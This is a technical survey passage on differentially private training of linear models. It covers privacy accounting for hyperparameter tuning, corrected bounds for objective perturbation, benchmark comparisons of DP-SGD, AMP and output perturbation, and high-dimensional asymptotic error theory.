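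Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, showed that the privacy loss also plateaus for non-convex losses on a bounded region. They require only that the gradients at two weight vectors differ by at most a constant times a power of the distance between the vectors, with an exponent between zero and one. Without convexity, a step can widen the gap between two runs, by a factor of up to 1 + ηβ for smooth losses, so noise added in later steps hides less of the initial gap. If that factor is 1.1, all the steps together hide the initial gap only about as well as five steps would in the convex case. The plateau is therefore higher and takes longer to reach. Chien and Li acknowledge that their bound does not improve on ordinary composition before the plateau, and that the constants for a whole neural network are large.

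These results do not cover adaptive step sizes or releasing the average of the weights over the run, a common way to reduce noise. Gradient clipping breaks the convex proof in general, but not for GLMs, because their clipped gradients are the gradients of another convex loss.

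## Counting the cost of hyperparameter tuning (Redberg and colleagues, 2023)

Iyengar and colleagues and Yu and colleagues disagreed about whether AMP or DP-SGD is more accurate, but neither study counted its hyperparameter search in the stated ε. Redberg and colleagues counted the search for DP-SGD, a practice that Mohapatra and colleagues had named "honest" tuning in 2022. Redberg and colleagues did not count it for AMP, because the privacy proof for objective perturbation does not depend on the learning rate. DP-SGD was the most accurate method when its search was not counted. Counting the search lowered DP-SGD's accuracy at ε = 0.1 by 3.3 percentage points on Adult and 16.5 on Synthetic-L, which made it less accurate than AMP on both.

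### How a search leaks information

Even a single tuned hyperparameter can reveal information about the training data. In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2021) trained a support vector machine on 40 synthetic points and tuned α, the penalty for points on the wrong side of the boundary. On the original data, raising α lowered the accuracy. After they added eight outliers to one class, accuracy peaked at an α of about 8. Anyone who sees the chosen α can therefore guess whether the outliers were in the data. Tuning without privacy and then training once with DP-SGD is common, but it does not satisfy the stated ε.

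Making every trial run private limits the leak but does not remove it. A search over ten learning rates with DP-SGD performs ten private computations on the same records, each with fresh noise. Releasing only the best model does not solve the problem. Papernot and Steinke describe an ε-private algorithm for which releasing the best of m runs has a privacy loss of the full mε.

The cost falls sharply if the number of runs is random:

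1. Draw the number of runs, K, from a fixed probability distribution.
2. For each run, pick a hyperparameter setting at random from a list and train a private model with it.
3. Score the models and release the best one, along with its settings.

Suppose a lucky result is slightly less likely on one dataset than on its neighbour. If an observer knows there were exactly 100 runs, a poor best result means that none of the 100 runs was lucky, and the small difference in probability counts 100 times. If the number of runs, K, is random, a poor best result may only mean that K was small.

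Papernot and Steinke state the cost in Rényi differential privacy, which bounds the privacy loss separately at each order α. Higher orders give more weight to rare, large losses. If one run has a Rényi privacy loss of ε at order α and ε̂ at order α̂, the whole search has a loss at order α of

ε′ = ε + (1 + η)(1 − 1/α̂)ε̂ + (1 + η) ln(1/γ)/α̂ + ln E[K]/(α − 1).

Here η and γ set the shape of the distribution of K, and E[K] is its mean. The formula depends on the number of runs only through logarithms. For pure differential privacy, both orders go to infinity and the formula reduces to (2 + η)ε. Liu and Talwar proved a bound of 3ε in 2019 for a geometric distribution, which is the case η = 1. The logarithmic distribution, with η = 0, lowers the bound to 2ε.

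The table gives the total ε for an example in which each training run has ρ = 0.1 in zero-concentrated differential privacy and δ = 10⁻⁵. It covers a fixed number of runs under composition and a random number with the same mean, drawn from the logarithmic distribution.

| Number of runs | Composition, fixed number | Private selection, random number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 3.6 |
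| 100 | 31.5 | 4.1 |

The drawback is that the analyst cannot plan the search, because the number of runs, K, is random. With a mean of ten runs, the logarithmic distribution gives a single run 27% of the time. In an example with a mean of 100 runs, Ponomareva and colleagues found that the most likely number was one and that there was a 60% chance of fewer than 50. A larger η makes K more predictable but increases the privacy loss.

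Private selection still requires much more noise at a small budget. If a whole search averaging ten runs must fit within ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, each run needs about 65% more noise than a single run without a search.

### Why the learning rate is free under objective perturbation

Objective perturbation draws its noise vector b once, before any optimisation. The perturbed objective then has exactly one minimiser, which every learning rate that converges will reach. An analyst can therefore try ten learning rates on the same perturbed objective and release one solution without additional privacy loss. The same holds for AMP with any optimiser that reaches its stopping threshold.

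The exemption does not cover an analyst who draws a new b for each trial and keeps the most accurate model, because selecting among private runs uses privacy budget. Tuning the noise level σ, the regularisation strength λ, the clipping bound or the output noise on private data also uses budget, since all four appear in the privacy formula. Of these, λ mattered most in Chaudhuri and colleagues' experiments. The learning rate can be tuned without using budget, but it affects how quickly the optimiser reaches the minimiser and hardly affects the accuracy there.

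Redberg and colleagues set the other hyperparameters with a rule that ignores the data, instead of tuning them. They chose the smallest λ that kept σ within 1.3 times the noise of a plain Gaussian mechanism at the same ε and δ. Under their tightest bound, at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this rule uses about a fifth of ε to hide the curvature of one record and gives a summed λ of about 50β. In their setup, that is roughly 0.0007 in averaged notation for Adult, with about 36,000 training records.

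### A tighter analysis of objective perturbation

Kifer and colleagues' 2012 formula for σ predates modern privacy accounting and had put objective perturbation at a disadvantage. Redberg and colleagues replaced it with a bound that needs only the normal distribution function. When the loss is summed over records and λ > β, the bound works in two steps.

1. Subtract the cost of hiding one record's curvature from the budget: ε̃ = ε − |ln(1 − β/λ)|.
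2. Compute the δ of a Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity L and noise σ at ε̃, using the exact relation, and double it.

The second step applies when ε̃ is at least L²/(2σ²), which holds at ordinary budgets. A slightly different expression covers smaller values of ε̃. The printed theorem omits the absolute value in step 1, but the proof includes it. Without it, weak regularisation would look more private than strong regularisation. The doubling occurs because the proof bounds the absolute value of the privacy loss, so large negative values count as if they were positive.

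The table applies the bounds to the earlier example with n = 10,000, an averaged λ of 0.01, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, for add/remove neighbours.

| Analysis | Noise per coordinate of b, in units of L |
|---|---|
| Kifer and colleagues, 2012 | 20.0 |
| Redberg and colleagues | 7.4 |
| Lower limit | 7.0 |

The lower limit on the noise comes from the special case of the loss ℓ(w; x) = x·w. For a dataset that holds the single record x and for an empty one, the minimisers of the perturbed objective are −(x + b)/λ and −b/λ. Releasing the minimiser is therefore the same as releasing x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, apart from a scale factor. No analysis that covers this loss can permit less noise than the Gaussian mechanism needs. In the example, a tighter analysis could reduce the noise by at most about 5%.

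Redberg and colleagues also derived a Rényi version of the bound, which they used in their experiments. It is looser but fits the private selection formula. Their version of AMP clips each record's gradient, so it can handle losses with unbounded gradients. For GLMs, clipping preserves convexity and the smoothness β, so the proof still holds.

### The missing GLM assumption

The same work corrected an error that had stood for about a decade. Kifer and colleagues' proof for objective perturbation stated that a record's gradient at the released weights was independent of the noise b, which is false in general because the released weights depend on b. Part of the privacy loss is the inner product of b with this gradient, divided by σ². If the weights were fixed in advance, this term would be a one-dimensional Gaussian variable with standard deviation L/σ, whatever the number of features.

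The argument holds for GLMs because a record's gradient always points along its feature vector x, and b affects only the gradient's length and sign. For features of length one, the inner product is therefore at most L times |b·x|, where x does not depend on b. Without the GLM structure, the gradient could point along b itself, and the inner product could reach L‖b‖, which grows with the square root of d.

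With σ = 7.4L, as in the example, the typical size of this term is 0.14 for a GLM. The general bound allows 1.4 for 100 features and 14 for 10,000. The privacy loss from the curvature, 0.0025 for a GLM, is also multiplied by d. These figures are upper limits from a proof, not measured leaks, but they are too large to give a useful guarantee for a model with many weights.

Chaudhuri and colleagues' 2011 proof implicitly required the same GLM structure, because it assumed that swapping one record changes the curvature matrix in at most two directions. Iyengar and colleagues stated the GLM assumption but still treated the gradient as independent of the noise. Logistic regression and the Huber SVM are GLMs, so the accuracies published for them remain valid.

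### The experiment

Redberg and colleagues trained binary classifiers on Adult, Synthetic-L, Synthetic-H and Gisette, with nine values of ε from 0.025 to 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. They scaled every record to length one, clipped gradients at √2 to allow for an intercept, and averaged ten trials. They compared:

- DP-SGD with ten learning rates, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹, and no charge for the search.
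- DP-SGD with honest tuning over the same range. The number of runs was a Poisson variable with a mean of about 15.4, so that it exceeded ten with 90% probability.
- AMP, solved with L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton optimiser, with ten learning rates between 0.08 and 0.5.

Both versions of DP-SGD used the Adam optimiser, batches of 256 records on average and 60 passes over the data. The table gives the test accuracy in per cent. Redberg and colleagues published the results for Synthetic-H and Gisette only as plots.

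| Dataset | ε | DP-SGD, search not counted | AMP | DP-SGD, honest tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.1 | 81.61 | 81.37 | 78.32 |
| Adult | 1 | 83.54 | 83.18 | 82.40 |
| Adult | 8 | 84.19 | 83.99 | 83.66 |
| Synthetic-L | 0.1 | 93.85 | 90.05 | 77.34 |
| Synthetic-L | 1 | 95.25 | 94.50 | 93.15 |
| Synthetic-L | 8 | 95.43 | 95.30 | 95.17 |

AMP beat DP-SGD in all six rows when the privacy cost of tuning DP-SGD was counted. On Adult, AMP led by 3.1 points at ε = 0.1, 0.8 at ε = 1 and 0.3 at ε = 8. On Synthetic-L, its lead shrank from 12.7 points to 0.1 over the same range. At a large budget, DP-SGD needs so little noise that the extra noise to cover tuning hardly affects accuracy.

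Redberg and colleagues raised two objections to their own design. They used Rényi accounting for every method because the best available bounds for private selection rely on it, although numerical accountants would let ordinary DP-SGD add less noise. They also tuned only the learning rate. Tuning the batch size and the number of passes might help DP-SGD when the search isn't counted against the privacy budget, but they expected it to hurt when the search is counted, because a larger search would use more of the budget.

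The learning-rate range raises a further doubt, because half of the grid was almost useless. Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate per step. Synthetic-L has about 8,000 training records, which gives around 1,900 steps. The five lowest rates are all below 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, so they could move a weight by only about 0.025 over the whole run. An analyst who knew that features had length one, and so knew the maximum curvature of the loss, would not have considered those rates.

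Missing the useful rates is a greater risk than doing extra runs, because the privacy loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of runs. Under the logarithmic distribution, halving the mean number of runs from ten to five would lower the noise by about 6% at ε = 0.1. If the honest search drew its rates at random from the whole range, about 11% of searches would have contained no rate above 0.01.

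On Synthetic-L, honest DP-SGD scored 93.15% at ε = 1, although it needed several times less noise than DP-SGD at ε = 0.1, which reached 93.85% when the hyperparameter search did not count against the privacy budget. This suggests that something besides noise lowered the honest runs' accuracy. Redberg and colleagues do not explain the reversal, so the 16.5-point drop at ε = 0.1 is a poor estimate of how much honest tuning must reduce accuracy.

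### The same ε = 0.1 in 2019 and 2023

Iyengar and colleagues also tested Adult and Synthetic-L at a stated ε of 0.1. Their DP-SGD results are comparable to the 2023 figures that don't count the hyperparameter search toward ε.

| Method | Adult, 2019 | Adult, 2023 | Synthetic-L, 2019 | Synthetic-L, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, search not counted | 78.5 | 81.61 | 81.6 | 93.85 |
| AMP | 79.1 | 81.37 | 83.1 | 90.05 |

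All four accuracies rose, and the ranking reversed. AMP led narrowly in 2019, but DP-SGD led in 2023, by 0.2 points on Adult and 3.8 on Synthetic-L. DP-SGD's 78.32% on Adult, which accounts for the privacy loss from the hyperparameter search, is close to the 2019 figure of 78.5% only by coincidence, since the 2019 figure left that loss out.

Much of the improvement comes from a looser privacy guarantee at the same ε. The 2L in Iyengar and colleagues' noise formula for AMP reflects replace-one neighbours, whereas Redberg and colleagues used add/remove neighbours, which halves the sensitivity. The 2019 benchmark also set δ to 1/n², about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for Adult's training records, compared with 10⁻⁵ in 2023. At ε = 0.1, the smaller δ requires about 1.65 times as much Gaussian noise. A Gaussian release that exactly meets the 2023 budget at ε = 0.1 would have an ε of about 0.35 on Adult and 0.31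 on Synthetic-L under the 2019 neighbour definition and δ.

Privacy accounting explains another part. For full-batch gradient descent on Adult, Rényi accounting with the improved conversion that Redberg and colleagues used cuts DP-SGD's noise from about 1.8 times the necessary amount to about 1.1 times. AMP's noise falls from about 1.6 times the necessary amount to at most 1.3 times. Together with the definitions, this means the 2019 runs on Adult had roughly five times as much noise for DP-SGD and four times as much for AMP. The larger reduction for DP-SGD is consistent with the change in ranking.

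The preprocessing also differed: Iyengar and colleagues clipped the features, whereas Redberg and colleagues scaled every record to length one, which also lengthens short records and so strengthens their signal relative to the noise. DP-SGD reached 95.43% on Synthetic-L at ε = 8, slightly more than the 94.9% that the 2019 benchmark reported without privacy. Less noise alone would not normally lift a private model above the non-private one, so the change in preprocessing must have helped.

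### Cheaper tuning since 2025

Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee*, extended private selection to runs with different privacy budgets. If the released model comes from a run with budget εᵢ, the whole search uses a budget of 2εᵢ plus an amount the analyst can make arbitrarily small, even if some discarded runs used far more. They cite Liu and Talwar's proof that, under pure differential privacy, a factor of about two is unavoidable for any general selection method that is even weakly useful.

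The theory for linear classifiers has the same logarithmic growth but much larger constants. *Adapting to Linear Separable Subsets with Large-Margin in Differentially Private Learning* (2025) uses Papernot and Steinke's method to tune the margin, the distance the classifier must keep between the classes. For 10,000 records, ten candidate margins, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, its theorem requires about 16 times as much noise per run as a single Gaussian mechanism at the same budget.

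*DC-SGD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the search for a clipping bound by setting the bound automatically during training. At each step, the algorithm sorts the gradient lengths into a histogram with 20 bins, adds noise to the counts, and uses them to estimate the error that different clipping bounds would cause. It uses the bound with the lowest estimated error at the next step. The histogram takes little of the privacy budget. If the noise multiplier would be 1 without the histogram, adding it raises the gradient noise by about 2%.

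Bu and Liu (2025), in *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy*, did the same for the learning rate. Their method, HyFreeDP, removes the clipping bound by scaling every record's gradient to the same length. It then sets the learning rate as follows.

1. Compute the noisy update direction as usual.
2. Every few steps, measure the batch loss at the current weights, one step forward and one step back along that direction, and add noise to the three values.
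3. Fit a parabola to the three noisy values and use its minimum as the new learning rate.

The loss is a single number, so hiding it takes far less noise than hiding a gradient with millions of coordinates. The method needs about 1% more gradient noise than DP-SGD with a fixed learning rate.

The table gives percentage test accuracies on image classification tasks. Wei and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, while Bu and Liu fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer, ViT-Small.

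| Study, task and ε | Search not counted | Search counted | No search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ResNet34, ε = 2 | 43.72 | 33.30 | 43.92 |
| Wei and colleagues, MNIST, small network, ε = 2 | 95.62 | 94.24 | 94.18 |
| Bu and Liu, CIFAR-10, ViT-Small, ε = 1 | 96.49 | 92.98 | 96.36 |
| Bu and Liu, CIFAR-100, ViT-Small, ε = 1 | 79.70 | 74.63 | 78.17 |

On CIFAR-10, both methods recovered nearly all the accuracy lost by counting the privacy budget used for tuning. On MNIST, automatic clipping did no better than a search that counted this budget, and both scored about 1.4 points lower than a search that did not.

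The middle column probably overstates the penalty. Wei and colleagues used composition to account for trying ten clipping bounds with DP-SGD. Private selection with ten runs on average would need only about half as much noise per run at ε = 2. Bu and Liu simulated private tuning by spending 85% of the budget on training, at learning rates near the best one. On CIFAR-100 with the larger ViT-Base model, this baseline reached 6.59% accuracy, against 67.18% for the uncounted search. A 15% cut in the budget should not lower accuracy that much, so the baseline seems to have failed for some other reason. The uncounted search is a fairer comparison for HyFreeDP, which stayed within 1.6 points of it in both ViT-Small rows.

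Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, instead tune a small network and transfer its learning rate to a large one. They show that the transfer works only if the ratio of noise to gradient signal is the same in each layer of the two networks, and they adjust the noise and clipping to meet this condition. This reduces the computation needed for the search, but any search on private records still uses privacy budget.

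All three methods target neural networks and have no published comparisons on linear models, so their effect on the 2023 ranking can only be inferred. If an automatic learning rate also required only about 1% more noise for DP-SGD on Adult, its accuracy at ε = 0.1 would stay near the 81.6% it reaches when tuning is not counted, level with AMP's 81.4%. On Synthetic-L, DP-SGD would lead by nearly four points. The advantage Redberg and colleagues found for AMP thus depends on assuming that DP-SGD has to search for its learning rate on private data.

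## Data with as many features as records (iDASH 2021 and an exact theory)

Redberg and colleagues published their exact accuracies for Adult and Synthetic-L, which have far more records than features. Medical and genetic datasets often have about as many features as records. On such data, *Training Differentially Private Models with Secure Multiparty Computation* (Pentyala, Railsback and colleagues, 2022) reported accuracies at ε = 1 of 87.98% for output perturbation, 69.77% for DP-SGD and 49.40% for objective perturbation. A check of the noise levels makes this result much weaker evidence for output perturbation. A better guide is a 2024 theory that gives the exact error when the number of features is proportional to the number of records. It shows that neither output nor objective perturbation is more accurate at every ratio of features to records.

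### The iDASH 2021 comparison

iDASH 2021 was a competition on confidential computing for medical and genetic data. Its training set held 831 patients from one simulated medical centre and 882 from another, so n = 1,713. Each patient had d = 1,874 yes/no features from insurance claims, and the task was to diagnose a heart disease, transthyretin amyloid cardiomyopathy. The data appear to come from Huda, Castaño and colleagues (2021), in *A machine learning model for identifying patients at risk for wild-type...*, who matched 1,071 patients with the disease to 1,071 without it. Their total of 2,142 equals the competition's training and test patients combined. Guessing therefore scores about 50%. A random forest trained without privacy reached 87% in the 2021 study.

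Pentyala and colleagues entered two versions of output perturbation. In the pooled version, the centres trained a single model and added the noise using secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic technique for computing on combined data that neither party can see. In the averaged version, each centre trained and perturbed its own model, and a server averaged the two. At ε = 3 the pooled version won the competition with 86.25% accuracy on 429 test patients, against 84.85% for the averaged version, a difference of six patients. The pooled version took about 15,000 seconds to train, and the averaged version took 0.27 seconds.

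The comparison with the other methods came in a separate experiment at ε = 1 with five-fold cross-validation.

| Method | Models trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Output perturbation | One, on pooled data | 87.98% |
| Output perturbation | Two, averaged | 85.79% |
| DP-SGD | Two, averaged | 69.77% |
| Objective perturbation | Two, averaged | 49.40% |

The two losing methods are fairly compared with the winner's 85.79%, because in that comparison all three learn from two separate halves of the data. Each half has about 685 training records, or 2.7 features per record.

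Pentyala and colleagues fixed the DP-SGD settings in advance and describe no search. They used batches of one record, 300 passes, a learning rate of 0.1, a clipping bound of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. That makes about 205,500 steps per model and requires a noise multiplier of about 3, so the noise vector at each step is about 130 times as long as the longest clipped gradient. The 685 records span at most 685 directions, so in nearly 1,200 others only noise changes the weights. The noise there accumulates to a standard deviation of about 0.1 × 3 × √205,500, or 136, per direction. New patients' features have components in those directions, so the noise affects their predictions. A much smaller learning rate would have reduced this effect, so 69.77% is a poor estimate of the accuracy DP-SGD can reach on these data.

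For objective perturbation, Pentyala and colleagues used a public software library and report no settings. The method's accuracy of 49.40% is at chance level, which means that the noise, or a fault in the set-up, had erased everything the model learned. The result therefore can't show how the method compares with others at a workable setting. The large number of features, which Pentyala and colleagues blame, can't explain the gap to output perturbation. If both methods used an averaged λ of 1, the curvature would lie between 1 and 1.25 in every direction, because with logistic loss the data add at most 1/4. Objective perturbation would then move the weights almost exactly as output perturbation does, and the two accuracies should nearly match.

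The more likely explanation is that the winning method received too little noise. For the averaged version, Pentyala and colleagues trained with scikit-learn at C = 1 and treated this as λ = 1. But scikit-learn sums the loss over records, while the noise formula they cite assumes an averaged loss, for which C = 1 means λ = 1/685. With λ = 1, the noise vector has an average length of 5.5 instead of the required 3,750 or so. The trained weight vector has a length of at most 31, so the correct noise would have made the predictions no better than guesses and the reported 85.79% impossible. The proof therefore supports an ε of about 685 for these models, not 1.

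The pooled version may have the same fault. The published update rule is unclear about whether gradients are summed or averaged. If they are averaged, the privacy guarantee holds, but the trained weight vector can be no longer than 0.40, while the noise vector has an average length of 2.7. Noise of that size is hard to reconcile with the accuracy on one fold, which was 87.42% at ε = 1 and 86.84% without noise.

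The iDASH result therefore doesn't show that output perturbation is the best choice when there are as many features as records. In the 2019 benchmark, AMP performed best on most of the datasets with many features, including the text data.

### Why ordinary error rates are empty here

*Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime* (Cynthia Dwork, Pranay Tankala and Linjun Zhang, 2024; revised February 2025) addresses the question with theory instead of a benchmark. It lets n and d grow together so that the ratio r = d/n approaches a constant, such as 0.5 or 2.

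Ordinary theory gives error rates such as d/n or √d/(nε), with unknown constants in front. They are informative when d/n shrinks towards zero, because the error then shrinks too, whatever the constant. At a fixed ratio the error does not shrink, and the constant is the whole answer. Take linear regression with d true weights, each between −1 and 1, and measure error as the average squared distance per weight. The best known guarantee says that an error of α² needs a number of records of order

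d/α² + d/(αε),

up to logarithms. With ε = 1 and n proportional to d, this promises only that α is below some unspecified constant. Releasing a vector of zeros uses no data and has an error of at most 1, so the guarantee may be no better than that.

The matching lower bounds have a similar defect. Bombari, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *High-Dimensional Private Linear Regression with Optimal Rates* that the privacy term in the standard lower bound is divided by log n. When the ratio of features to records is fixed, this term therefore vanishes relative to the ordinary statistical error as n grows, as if privacy added no error. The upper bounds have extra logarithmic factors and grow without limit.

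### The exact error of the two methods

The theory covers a variant of linear regression with Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones, so no gradient exceeds a cap L. Objective perturbation minimises

Σ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + ν ξ·w,

where ξ is a standard Gaussian vector and ν is the noise level. The loss here is a sum over records, so λ is n times the averaged value. The features are independent with mean zero and variance 1/d, which gives each record a length of about one. The labels come from a true weight vector w* plus label noise of variance v, and κ² is the average squared true weight.

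Two unknowns then determine the result. One is the error E, the average squared distance per weight between the released weights and w*. The other, t, measures how far the minimiser moves when the noise tilts the objective. They solve

E = t² (A/r + λ²κ² + ν²),

t = (1/λ) (1 − (p/r) · t/(1 + t)).

A is the average squared residual on the training records after capping at L, and p is the share of residuals below the cap. Both depend on E and t, so a computer has to solve the equations together, but there are only two, whatever the size of the dataset.

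The released weights behave like

(1 − tλ) w* − tν ξ + sampling error.

The first term is the shrinkage from the regulariser, and the second is the privacy noise. If the data added no curvature, t would equal 1/λ. More records per feature lower t. For this model, that is the exact form of the curvature effect that favoured objective perturbation in 2011.

Output perturbation needs no new theory. Setting ν = 0 in the equations gives the error E₀ of the model before any noise, and adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation ν to the weights raises it to

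E₀ + ν².

Logistic regression requires three equations instead of two because the factor by which the weights shrink is an additional unknown. Output perturbation again adds ν² to the noiseless error.

The proof uses a theorem that replaces the random table of n × d feature values with two random vectors, one of length n and one of length d. The conditions for a minimum then reduce to the two equations. The theorem applies to Gaussian features, which are unbounded, but privacy requires bounded records. A further result shows that bounded features with the same mean and variance give the same error in the limit.

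### The price of privacy for objective perturbation

The error formulas take ν as given, so a comparison also needs the privacy loss that each ν implies. For GLMs, Dwork, Tankala and Zhang prove that objective perturbation satisfies zero-concentrated differential privacy with

ρ = ln(1 + β/λ) + L²/(2ν²) + √(2/π) · L/ν,

for add/remove neighbours and records of length at most one. The paper writes s for the smoothness β. The middle term is the cost of a plain Gaussian mechanism. The last one comes from bounding the absolute value of the privacy loss, and the first hides the change in curvature when one record enters or leaves.

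That first term improves on the analysis by Redberg and colleagues, which has |ln(1 − β/λ)| in its place and works only for λ above β. The new bound holds for any positive λ. The proof uses the determinant that measures how the mapping from noise to weights scales volumes. Adding a record multiplies this determinant by a factor between 1 and 1 + β/λ, so the logarithm of the factor is at most ln(1 + β/λ), which is the new term. For logistic loss, where β = 1/4, and a summed λ of 0.5, the term falls from 0.69 to 0.41.

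The single-number bound is still loose. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the budget corresponds to a ρ of about 0.021. With λ = 1, the curvature term alone is 0.22, so no amount of noise meets the budget, and λ would have to be at least 12. The paper also gives a direct (ε, δ) bound, which allows λ = 1 and requires ν to be about 4.9L.

### Neither method wins at every ratio

Output perturbation has a sensitivity of L/λ and no curvature term, so it needs ν = L/(λ√(2ρ)). Dwork, Tankala and Zhang plotted the two methods' error against the ratio of features to records and found that, at many privacy levels, neither method had the lower error at every ratio. They warn that this result depends heavily on the privacy bounds used.

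To show the size of this effect, the example below uses the settings of the paper's regression plot (L = 1, κ² = 1 and v = 0.01), with λ fixed at 2 and ρ = 1. This is a generous privacy budget, equivalent to ε of about 6.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for a Gaussian mechanism. Solving the equations gives the errors below, where releasing all zeros would give an error of 1.

| d/n | No noise | Output perturbation | Objective perturbation, ρ bound | Objective perturbation, (ε, δ) bound |
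|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.160 | 0.063 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.360 | 0.485 | 0.709 | 0.419 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.725 | 1.156 | 0.696 |
| 2 | 0.778 | 0.903 | 1.458 | 0.898 |

Under the ρ bound, objective perturbation does clearly better with ten records per feature and clearly worse with two or fewer. Under the (ε, δ) bound at the same budget, it does better in every row, though by only 0.005 in the last. The two right-hand columns use the same algorithm and data and differ only in the proof. The trend across rows is the more reliable finding. As records become scarce, the data supply less curvature, t approaches 1/λ, and objective perturbation loses its advantage but still uses part of its privacy budget to hide the curvature. Choosing λ separately for each method and ratio would change the numbers.

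### What happens as d approaches n

The equations simplify when L goes to infinity, which turns the Huber loss into squared loss, and λ goes to zero. With more records than features, the error of objective perturbation becomes

E = r/(1 − r) · v + r²/(1 − r)³ · ν².

The first part is the error of ordinary least squares, and the second is the error added by the privacy noise. With label noise of variance v = 0.04 and ν = 0.2, the non-private error at r = 0.5 is 0.04 and the privacy noise adds 0.08. At r = 0.9 the non-private error is 0.36 and the privacy noise adds 32.4. If the true weights have an average square of 1, releasing all zeros gives a lower error once r reaches about 0.72.

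The cube in the denominator comes from directions in which the training records vary little. For features of this kind, the flattest direction has a curvature of (1 − √r)²/r, which is 0.17 at r = 0.5 and 0.003 at r = 0.9. A few such directions produce nearly all the error. They are flat only because the sample is small, and new records vary in them as much as in any other direction, so errors there do harm. On real data, errors in flat directions often do little harm.

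When there are more features than records, the loss has no curvature in some directions, so any positive ν makes the error infinite in this limit. The non-private error stays finite and equals v/(r − 1) + κ²(r − 1)/r.

The training error behaves differently. Its average squared residual is

(1 − r) v + r²/(1 − r) · ν² when d is less than n, and

r/(r − 1) · ν² when d is greater than n.

| d/n | Training error, no noise | Training error, ν = 0.2 |
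|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.328 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.440 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.080 |

Without noise, the training error falls steadily as features are added and reaches zero at d = n, where the model can fit every label exactly. With noise, the error rises sharply around d = n and then falls again. Dwork, Tankala and Zhang were the first to describe this spike. Beyond d = n, the weights still drift without limit in directions where the training records have no component, but this doesn't change the predictions on those records. Only noise in the directions that the records span affects the training error, and the loss has almost no curvature in the flattest of these when d is close to n.

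This example describes accuracy only. The privacy bound diverges in the same limit, because L²/(2ν²) goes to infinity with L and ln(1 + β/λ) goes to infinity as λ approaches zero, so the noise level of 0.2 gives no privacy guarantee. The simulations that the paper uses to check its formulas are also far from a useful privacy budget. They set L = 10 and ν = 0.2 for Huber regression, which gives a ρ of at least 1,290. They confirm the error equations well, even though each simulated dataset had only about 1,000 feature values, for instance 50 records with 20 features.

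### How far the theory reaches

The formulas assume independent features with equal variance and labels that follow the model exactly. Medical claims don't meet these assumptions. Huda and colleagues recorded each diagnosis at three levels of detail, from broad category to specific description, so many of their columns overlap. Such data vary mostly along a few directions and behave as if they had fewer features, which should help objective perturbation and gradient methods. Dwork, Tankala and Zhang expect their results to extend to correlated features but do not prove it.

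The theory computes an algorithm's error exactly, but its privacy guarantees are ordinary worst-case bounds, as *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Differentially Private PCA* (2025) notes in its review of this work. The true privacy loss may therefore be well below the stated one, and the table above shows that this can reverse a ranking.

The theory is weakest for DP-SGD. The 2024 results cover full-batch noisy gradient descent for a number of steps T that stays fixed while the data grow, and the number of equations grows with T². The results also need smoothed versions of the two losses, in which the training labels contain no randomness, so they do not strictly apply to standard logistic regression. The theorem extending the results to bounded features has an error term that shrinks like n^(−1/(CT³)) for some constant C. With ten steps and C = 1, that factor is still 0.98 at a billion records.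 Simulations matched the predictions, but the theory gives no ranking of DP-SGD against the other two methods for runs of the usual length.

Two later papers go further for a single pass over the data with squared loss. *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues, 2025) derives the error throughout training and splits it into the error of noiseless gradient descent, the fluctuation from sampling records one at a time, and the effect of the privacy noise. The algorithm it studies does not clip gradients. The privacy analysis applies to a continuous random process that approximates the algorithm, and the paper conjectures that the two have the same distribution in the limit.

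Bombari and colleagues keep the clipping and prove a conventional privacy guarantee for the algorithm itself. For well-conditioned data their method has an error of order

r + r²/ρ²,

where the privacy budget is ρ²/2 in zero-concentrated differential privacy, and they prove that no private method can have a better rate. They reach it by clipping below the typical gradient length and lowering the learning rate during the pass. Earlier analyses had set the clipping bound high enough that almost nothing was clipped, which requires more noise and produced the unwanted logarithms. The result is again a rate without constants. It shows that gradient methods can learn when the number of records is a sufficiently large multiple of the number of features, but it doesn't show whether they beat output or objective perturbation at a given ratio.

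## Linear and neural models side by side (DP-UTIL, 2021)

All the comparisons so far trained linear models. Jarin and Eshete (2021), in *DP-UTIL*, tested logistic regression and a neural network on the same data. They tried five places to add noise for logistic regression but only three for the network, leaving out output and objective perturbation. Neither method has a usable privacy proof for an ordinary network, and attempts to supply one either change the model or work only on small problems. On logistic regression, output perturbation lost the most accuracy, largely because the regularisation was too weak for it.

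### Five places to add noise

- Input perturbation adds noise to every training record before training starts.
- Objective perturbation came from IBM's Diffprivlib library, which follows Chaudhuri and colleagues' pure-privacy method.
- Gradient perturbation was DP-SGD with the Adam optimiser and the moments accountant.
- Output perturbation added Gaussian noise to the trained weights, with a sensitivity of 2/(nλ).
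- Prediction perturbation leaves the model alone and adds noise to its answers. Jarin and Eshete used PATE, a method that splits the records among 30 or 40 "teacher" models, adds Laplace noise to the count of their votes for each label, and returns the winner.

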